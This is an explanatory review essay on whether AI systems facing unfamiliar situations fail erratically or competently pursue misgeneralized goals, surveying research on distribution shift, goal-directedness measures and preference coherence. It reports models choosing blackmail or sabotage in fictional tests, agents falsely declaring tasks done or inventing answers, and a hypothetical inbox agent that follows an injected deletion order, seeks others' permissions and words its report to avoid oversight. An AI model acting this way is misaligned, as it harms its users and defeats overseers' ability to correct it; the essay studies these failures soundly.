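# Do unfamiliar situations make AI systems pursue goals coherently, or only fail erratically?

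## What it means for a situation to be outside a model's training

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for tasks that developers could only partly foresee, so a system eventually meets situations unlike any of the examples it learned from. Researchers disagree about what happens then. Some expect the system to become erratic, and the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has gone further, proposing a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Others expect the system's skills to carry over and serve a goal that nobody intended. The disagreement matters most for AI agents, which take many actions in a row, such as sending emails or editing files, with little human supervision.

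### Training, deployment and distribution shift

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Deployment is the period after training, when people use the finished system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns from them to predict how a text continues. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses, a person or a program scores them, and the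 algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, is only a signal for adjusting the model's weights, and a model can score well without having learned what its designers intended.

Training produces a policy, a rule that takes everything the system has seen so far in a task and yields its next action. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "policy" for the part of an agent that picks actions and "harness" for the surrounding software that runs tools and stores notes. A language model's policy yields probabilities for possible continuations, and software then draws one of the likely ones at random, a step called sampling. The same email can therefore get different replies on different days, so one strange reply is weak evidence about what a system usually does.

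Researchers decide whether a situation lies outside training by comparing two distributions, which describe how often each kind of situation occurs in training and in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the two, written p_train ≠ p_test. The distribution of situations, p(x), can change while the correct response y to each situation x stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that engineers train on daytime images and then run at night. The relationship between situations and correct responses, p(y|x), can also change while the situations look the same, so that a response that used to be correct is now wrong. Finally, the mix of correct responses, p(y), can change on its own, as when invoices grow from a tenth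 of an office's mail to half of it but each invoice looks the same as before.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) draws a clean line between training and use, and openly calls this a simplification. In practice, a model partly causes the changes in the inputs it receives. Its outputs change how people write to it, and some of the resulting text ends up in the next round of training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out.

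### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An input unlike the training data is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD, but that yes-or-no label is too coarse to predict much. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks, and pictures the training data as an island. If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, because training data surround it but none match its number of tines. A six-tined fork is in a bay, surrounded on most dimensions but outside the training range in number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is out at sea, far from the training data. The post says the same of training a chatbot and hoping that it will generalize to running the world.

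Situations can differ from a model's training in kind as well as in degree. At one extreme, the input is garbled or alien, and the model will most likely just misunderstand it. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models harmful requests in altered text. The models misread about 66% of the requests under the most opaque alteration, compared with 0.3% in plain text, often responding to an unrelated, harmless request instead, such as one for a tomato sauce recipe.

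A much subtler departure from training keeps the task familiar but breaks one correlation. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small open model, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, to answer questions about places and simple calculations by calling software tools. They then changed the tools. In one test, a tool that had always multiplied by 0.5 kept its name and interface, but its description now gave the factor as 0.1. The imitation-trained copy tended to use the old factor, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning more often followed the new description. The two copies started from the same weights, so the shift alone was not enough to predict how each would respond.

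A situation can also be new even though every part of it is familiar. Lv and colleagues kept the same tools but reversed the order in which they depended on each other, so that a step which used to come second now had to come first. Although the documentation stated the new order, accuracy dropped steeply for both copies, and they often carried on as if the old order still held. Real situations can be worse because they can differ from the training in several ways at once. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call this compositional shift and give the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. They add that nobody can list in advance all the shifts an open-ended deployment will bring.

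Finally, a run can be far longer than any in training even if no single step looks unusual. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. On long-horizon tasks, they report, agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal they were given. Models can sometimes handle the extra length. Ngo and colleagues cite work in which pretrained models solved longer instances of algorithmic tasks than any they had met in fine-tuning. But unlike a model answering a single question, an agent adds each observation to a history that all its later actions depend on. Lv and colleagues describe how one early misreading can therefore compound along the whole trajectory (the full sequence of observations and actions in a run). After enough steps, an agent's own actions may have led it into a situation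 far from any in its training.

### Unfamiliar to which stage of training?

Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)* gives the example of a model trained only on synthetic children's stories without spelling mistakes. A typo is wholly out of distribution for that model but ordinary for one trained on a large part of the internet. For models trained on that much text, it is hard to find any input that is certainly out of distribution.

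Models are trained in stages, and an input can be familiar from one stage but not from another. Wang and colleagues therefore define the term separately for each stage k. An input x is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for example if its probability falls below some threshold τ_k. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary in the pretraining data but unlike the instruction examples used in post-training. If the model then fails, it probably has the relevant knowledge but hasn't learned to apply it to such a request. The definition can be hard to apply because developers often do not disclose their pretraining data.

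Situations that are familiar from pretraining but not from post-training are probably the most important kind for language models. Models can still behave as intended in them. OpenAI post-trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and the model also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned some general representation of obedience, which pretraining on several languages would have made easier.

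A model can also act harmfully in a situation its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. In these tests the model worked as an agent with tools and faced an ethical dilemma, but nearly all of its training in harmless behavior had consisted of chat without tools. The researchers argue that where this training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, and science fiction contains many AIs that behave badly.

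Their evidence comes mostly from changing the training and observing the effect. Misconduct became less frequent when they added fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't aimed at the test scenarios. It also fell when they added descriptions of tools to the old chat exercises, although the tools were of no use there. A small set of chats in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice improved behavior in the tests as much as a set 28 times as large that closely imitated the tests. These results don't prove the researchers' explanation, since the changes could have worked for other reasons, and they come from a developer's studies of its own models. The researchers also checked the main rival explanation, that other parts of post-training had accidentally rewarded misconduct. They found that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, which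 counts against that explanation.

In the advice result, good behavior carried over from advising users to acting alone with tools, even though the two are very different. A model can therefore generalize well, not just badly, to situations that its post-training didn't cover.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can do well on a supposedly new test because the test resembles something in pretraining. The model can still fail when the goals, the form of interaction or some hidden assumption changes, so the test result can make it seem more robust than it is.

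### What an office agent might do

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent manage its shared inbox. A user asks the agent to file the week's invoices and write a summary. One of the messages is a notice, forwarded from a former IT contractor, saying that automated assistants must delete all mail older than thirty days before they do anything else. No developer foresaw this situation. In the agent's training, orders nearly always came from someone entitled to give them, but this one does not. The agent is familiar with emails, orders and delete commands, but not with this combination of them.

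The agent may do what its developers intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says to treat instructions inside an email as information, not commands. An agent that had learned this principle would leave the old mail alone, file the invoices and mention the notice in its summary.

Or it may fall back on a default, such as stopping or refusing, and the firm loses little more than an afternoon. The experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that agents need to learn to do this in situations they can't handle. When an essential tool failed for good and the task became impossible, their model refused in 12% of cases before the researchers trained it, and in 0.3% at most after it had learned to imitate successful runs. Mixing altered runs into the training, some of which ended in an explicit refusal, raised the figure to about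 98% or more. The effect was large, though the experiment tested only one small model on simple tasks.

The agent may act erratically. It might delete ten messages and stop in one run, file every invoice twice in another, and report a finished job with nothing filed in a third. No single aim would explain all three. Ngo and colleagues use the term capability misgeneralization for incompetent behavior outside the training distribution. Such incompetence need not be random, since an agent might consistently file invoices under the wrong year.

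The agent might also commit a single harmful act without a plan behind it. It deletes the old mail because the notice is worded like an order, then goes back to the invoices. If the delete command had failed, it would have dropped the matter. Lv and colleagues saw something similar when tools failed in their experiment. The copy trained with reinforcement learning often remarked that a tool was unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. The researchers attribute this to rewards designed as if every task had a solution. This tendency is real and regular, but it is narrow and doesn't require the agent to look ahead.

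The last possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue some other goal. Suppose that in training an empty inbox always accompanied a satisfied user, and the agent learned to empty the inbox. The empty inbox is then a proxy, something that accompanied the intended goal in training but may not accompany it later. The agent can use the notice to empty the inbox quickly. If it lacks permission to delete, it looks for an account that has permission, or moves the old mail to a folder where nobody will look, and it words the summary so that the user has no reason to step in.

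Someone who sees only that the old mail is gone cannot tell which of the harmful outcomes occurred. Telling them apart takes repeated runs, including some with obstacles in the way. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Erratic failures resemble accidents in that they happen at some rate, and backups, spending limits and a second check can limit the damage even if nobody works out what the agent was after. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can adapt to those same measures by trying another route when one is blocked. Making the system more capable may not help either. Ngo and colleagues observe that an agent which gets better at predicting the results of its actions will blunder less, but if its goal is wrong, it will also plan more effectively toward that goal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked a similar question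 about each case of misconduct they found in simulated deployments, namely whether the agent had made an ordinary mistake or had understood the conflict with its operator and gone ahead. Erratic failures can still be severe, since an agent with access to a firm's only copy of its records can destroy them by accident.

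## What counts as coherent pursuit of a goal

An office agent that deletes ten messages in one run and files every invoice twice in the next is clearly not pursuing a goal. Most cases are harder to judge, partly because researchers use "coherent" for several different properties, and a system can fully have one while lacking the others. Proof that a model is coherent in one sense may therefore be little evidence of whether it would pursue a wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation.

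### Five meanings of "coherent"

In decision theory, coherence is a property of preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one they prefer. After three swaps, a trader can return this person to their original drink, three cents poorer. Preferences that contain no such circles are called transitive.

Researchers who study errors usually call a system coherent if it does the same thing on repeated attempts. One measure of this consistency is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts. Researchers who study agents more often ask whether a system keeps one aim through a whole trajectory, and may also ask whether its parts undo one another's work. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 each do their own job well, but together they waste electricity. A system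 may also be coherent in the sense that when one route to an outcome is blocked, it takes another.

The table applies these meanings to a falling rock, a thermostat, a program that answers 54 whenever someone asks for 7 × 8, and a person who keeps bees, studies Portuguese and repairs motorbikes.

| | Rock | Thermostat | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences without contradictions | Has none | Yes | Yes, trivially | Often |
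| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One aim through a trajectory | No aim | Yes | No trajectory | Within each project |
| Parts that do not undo one another's work | No working parts | Yes | Nothing to undo | Mostly, though projects compete for time |
| Recovery from obstacles | No | A little | No | Yes |

The program gives the same answer every time, so its error-incoherence on this question is 0, but it isn't trying to make anyone believe that 7 × 8 is 54. If the user objects, it just prints 54 again. The person behaves less consistently but does pursue a goal. Two of their free Saturdays might have nothing in common, but when the local shop runs out of a motorbike part, they order it online.

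Recovery is a matter of degree. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, but if someone cuts the heater's cable, the thermostat keeps switching a circuit that no longer works. Recovery is probably the most important of the five properties for safety, because a system that can get around other obstacles may also get around safeguards.

### Why any behavior fits some utility function

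Arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals often start from preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. An essay from AI Impacts reconstructs the usual argument: whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected sum. Otherwise it risks choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. A highly capable agent would presumably notice such losses and stop making them. (The premise is itself in dispute, as the title of the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* makes clear.)

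The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, grants that one could model such an agent as maximizing expected utility, but points out that one can do this for any behavior whatsoever. Take any policy. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

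The policy earns 1 at every step and every other policy earns less, so it maximizes U. The erratic office agent, for example, earns 1 for deleting a message and 1 for stopping after ten. But nobody could have used U to predict what the agent would do, because writing U down requires already knowing the agent's behavior.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training is one possible connection. Developers reward agents for results, such as software that passes its tests, and an agent that runs in circles receives less reward. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed agents, but it depends on how developers train them. Shah disputes the narrower claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness, and treats whether people are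 likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question.

A useful test of goal-directedness must therefore be one that some systems fail. To build one, researchers can define utility over outcomes in the world, such as the state of the inbox, and exclude the system's own actions. They can treat complicated utility functions as less plausible, so that a list of everything the system did is a poor explanation. They can also compare the best goal-based explanation with one that uses no goals, or fix the supposed goal in advance and check whether it still predicts behavior when the situation changes.

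### Agents and devices

The comparison with a goal-free explanation is the basis of a test by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. In the test, a "device" follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" picks actions that serve some reward function, with occasional mistakes. Both hypotheses start with a probability of one half. After a trajectory, Bayes' rule gives

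P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over possible goals and error rates, and M_d is their probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over possible rules.

An example shows how their formulas work. A cleaning robot can move up, down, left or right. Its previous move was right, and its next six are right, right, up, up, right, up, which take it through some side doors to its charging dock. No wall ever forces it to turn. Suppose it has only two possible goals, the dock and the front door behind it, and each of the six moves is the single best move toward the dock.

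The agent hypothesis does not specify how often the robot makes mistakes. If all error rates are equally likely at the start, the probability that the next move is a best one is (best moves so far + 1) / (moves so far + 2). If the rule in the device hypothesis depends only on the context, meaning the robot's last move and what is directly ahead, the probability of a move is (times the robot has made that move in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4), where 4 is the number of possible moves.

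| Step | Last move | New move | Agent heading for the dock | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | right | right | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 3 | right | up | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | up | up | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 5 | up | right | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 6 | right | up | 6/7 | 2/7 |
| Product | | | 1/7 | 1/4200 |

The dock has half of the prior weight among goals, so it contributes 1/14, or about 0.0714, to M_g. The front door adds only about 0.0001 because the robot moved away from it every time. M_d is about 0.00024. The trajectory is therefore about 300 times as likely under the agent hypothesis, and the probability that the robot is an agent rises from 50% to 99.7%. The decisive evidence is the robot's turn, which the dock explains and nothing in its immediate surroundings does.

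Orseau and colleagues tried the test on trajectories in a grid with four colored balloons as possible goals. A direct path to one balloon was roughly 900 times more likely for an agent than for a device. Running in circles for 25 steps was hundreds of millions of times more likely for a device. The test still attributed a 66-step path to an agent, though 36 steps would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach. A hundred random moves fit both hypotheses badly, but the test gave the device a 92% probability.

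In one trajectory, the system headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. Modeling the system as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this worse than modeling it as a device, but modeling it as an agent that occasionally switches goals explained it far better than either. Someone with many unrelated projects can therefore count as an agent, provided that each project lasts long enough for an observer to recognize it.

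The other cases come out mostly as expected. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. The program that prints 54 has an extremely short description as a device. The thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, is a more surprising case. It can pick strong moves without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. So a system can pass the test without planning internally.

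Whether behavior counts as coherent pursuit of a goal also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. If the robot could sense a radio signal from the dock, an observer could predict its moves about as well by assuming that it follows the signal as by assuming that it wants to recharge.

### How much a goal helps to predict behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which gives a degree instead of sorting systems into two categories. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

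The calculation starts with a candidate utility function. For each level of success that an agent could reach, the researchers construct the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, these policies choose action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of a). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy approaches perfect play. MEG takes the β that predicts the real behavior best and compares it with blind guessing:

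MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of options)].

With several decisions, the terms for each are added up.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behavior also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the cheese's location predicts its behavior equally well.

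The score for the program that prints 54 depends heavily on which goal is tested. Suppose the program has 100 possible answers, 99 of them wrong. The goal of being wrong scores only log(100/99), or 0.01, because it doesn't predict which wrong answer the program will print. The goal of printing 54 scores log 100, or 4.6, the highest possible value, but this is the same as Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting the investigator measure goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would reveal little, for the same reason. The rock scores zero for every goal because it has only one option at any moment.

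MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a target square and a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score fell toward zero. The score for reaching the target also fell when they kept the policy optimal but enlarged the target, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was trying to succeed.

MEG describes behavior only in the situations where it is measured, which is its main weakness for studying unfamiliar ones. Two goals that always coincide in training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in the video game CoinRun, predict the training behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment,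 and it may be infeasible for large problems.

### Whether a model uses the skills it has

An agent can fail in a new setting because it lacks a skill or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. A score based only on success cannot separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved:

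GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average of 15 cm, and full use of the model's skills would give 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because 16 is halfway between the two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

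The researchers tested each of a model's skills separately, then used simulations to estimate what the model would achieve if it used those skills fully. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was noisy, but the models could repeat it as often as they liked. Some tasks required them to find the tallest pair of blocks, and others to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, the simulator replaced 20% of the models' actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

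The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer models have long since surpassed them. Most fell short of full goal-directedness even on these modest tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one per block and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to specification but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully.

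The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model. The researchers tried adding encouragement to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt, which helped but did not close the gap.

Everitt and colleagues also directly tested whether models recover from a setback. They asked the models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. The models could then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the other tasks tended to rebuild more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

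A low score could still mean either that a model is erratic or that it is pursuing something else, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. For example, developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be consistently pursuing that aim.

### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Researchers can test for coherence without watching a model work, by asking it to choose between outcomes and checking whether its choices contradict one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that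 it prefers one outcome to another.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for some noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1 using the bell curve. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit across many pairs means that a single ranking accounts for most of the choices.

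Larger models had more consistent preferences. Choosing by coin flip would produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This last result shows consistency beyond "A or B" questions, but it still measures what models say they would choose, not whether they would work towards it.

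Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between pairs from the same set of countries on a scale. It favored some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but answered "no preference" for every pair when it had one.

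Always answering "no preference" is consistent. The experiment undermines the inference from a consistent ranking to a strong preference, because a model forced to choose may break ties using weak associations. But a neutral answer may be only what developers have taught the model to say. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. The comparison covers one model and can't settle whether its forced choices or its neutral answers better reflect what it would do.

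The format of a question also affects less sensitive answers. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models questions from a cross-national survey collection, then varied the format by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. Asking the models to explain themselves before rating job applicants' cover letters also changed many of the ratings.

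A similar problem arises when models estimate what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's estimates of a person's willingness to pay agreed with one another. For example, someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. No single utility function could accurately represent the models' answers. This result is about models' judgments of people, not their own preferences, but it shows that consistency on one kind of question need not carry over to another.

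The most direct test of whether preferences act as goals is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

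The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since a plain appeal to make an effort produced the winning text 76.8% of the time. They also took some account of consequences. When winning would fund something generally harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor. But they did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highest, even though their rankings were consistent. Zhou and Ackerman note that earlier research did find links between models' preferences and their donation advice and refusals, so preferences may affect behavior more when a model chooses directly between outcomes than when it has to work toward one.

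## How neural networks respond to inputs unlike their training data

Experiments since 2023 suggest that neural networks often fall back on a default answer when an input is unlike their training data, and that one can predict this default from how they were trained. There is also evidence that such inputs produce more or less arbitrary outputs, and the belief that neural networks generally respond this way is part of the reason people expect AI systems to fail erratically in new situations.

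### Confident errors far from the training data

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognize but that good image classifiers labeled with 99.99% confidence. A classifier might label white noise as a lion, for example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, treated such confidence as a danger in itself. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, people may not think to check it.

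*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for this overconfidence. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Because the outermost regions are infinite, the gaps between the scores for different classes keep growing as an input moves outward. The classifier converts these scores to probabilities using exponentials, so a growing gap pushes the leading class's probability towards 100%. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%.

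Neither result shows how networks usually respond to unfamiliar inputs. The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found their images by deliberate search. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested inputs that nobody had optimized to fool the network. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Still, in random pairings of a correctly classified digit with a noise image, the classifier was more confident about the digit roughly 90% of the time.

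### Reversion to the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that this drop in confidence is part of a broader pattern. As inputs move away from the training data, they argue, a network's outputs tend to approach the best answer it could give without looking at the input at all. This "optimal constant solution" is the c that minimizes the average training loss,

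(1/N) × Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the penalty for answering c when the truth is yᵢ.

Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs, and its training data contain four people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70. If it gave the same answer c for every photograph, its squared error for a person aged y would be L = (c − y)². Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives Σ(c − yᵢ) = 0, so the best constant answer is the mean, 40. Its average loss is 350, compared with 375 for an answer of 35. A network that reverts completely to the best constant answer would therefore estimate 40 for any sufficiently strange photograph.

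Now suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data. It outputs three probabilities, and the usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. A constant answer (c₁, c₂, c₃) has an average loss of

−(0.5 log c₁ + 0.3 log c₂ + 0.2 log c₃).

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, shifting probability from one animal to another cannot reduce the loss, which requires 0.5/c₁ = 0.3/c₂ = 0.2/c₃. The best constant is therefore (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the frequencies themselves. Its loss is 1.03, compared with 1.10 for giving each animal a probability of one third and 2.31 for being 98% sure of a cat. In this example, a network that fully reverts to the best constant is unsure, the opposite of what the older belief predicts.

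Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on seven image datasets and one of Amazon reviews. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as blur or noise, and others were natural. For example, a network trained on product photos of furniture was tested on clip art, and one trained on images of skin lesions was tested on patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each new dataset was, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the best constant. This held for three kinds of loss and several network designs. Some of the networks also estimated their own uncertainty, and those estimates increased on unfamiliar inputs, which is evidence that outputs don't simply shrink.

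The proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in its internal signals, the ones that mattered for the training data. An unfamiliar input produces signals that mostly point in other directions, so they fade from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer whatever the input. The researchers measured this fading directly. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the best single answer to give for every input. They also proved a version of the result for simplified networks.

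Not all unfamiliar inputs make a network revert to the constant. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs away from the constant, apparently because they activated the network's learned features more strongly than real digits did. A network that estimated age reverted when faces were blurry but not when they were speckled with noise. It gave the speckled faces higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can strongly activate features the network has learned, and then the network doesn't revert.

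Even where the trend holds, a network's output may not be close to the constant. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was far from the constant for ten roughly equally common digits, which is about 10% each. Some networks do not approach a constant at all. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network's output continues in roughly a straight line, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows without bound. The researchers expect this from networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no layers that rescale the internal signals. Both kinds of failure are systematic, but Rocha and colleagues consider the constant in some ways more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than a wild one.

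Whether reverting to a constant prediction makes a system cautious depends on what it was trained to output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues built two systems that could either name the object in an image or abstain. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One system predicted the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any given class is its average reward, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining is better than that, so this system abstained more often as the images became noisier. The other system was an ordinary classifier. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training, so it almost never abstained, however strange the image. The two did about equally well on familiar images, so a developer who tested only those would have had little reason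 to prefer one.

### What language models do when they do not know

A language model's default response to unfamiliar inputs depends less on its training data as a whole than on the fine-tuning examples that ask for facts the pretrained model doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied these examples in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. The model struggles to learn the right answer to each one, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. The researchers call this a "blind guess" and expected the model to give one whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

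Researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. For one copy, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first copy's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. The researchers also trained a model on trivia questions, with the unfamiliar ones relabeled "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions instead, the model gave that answer regardless of whether it was likely to know the correct one.

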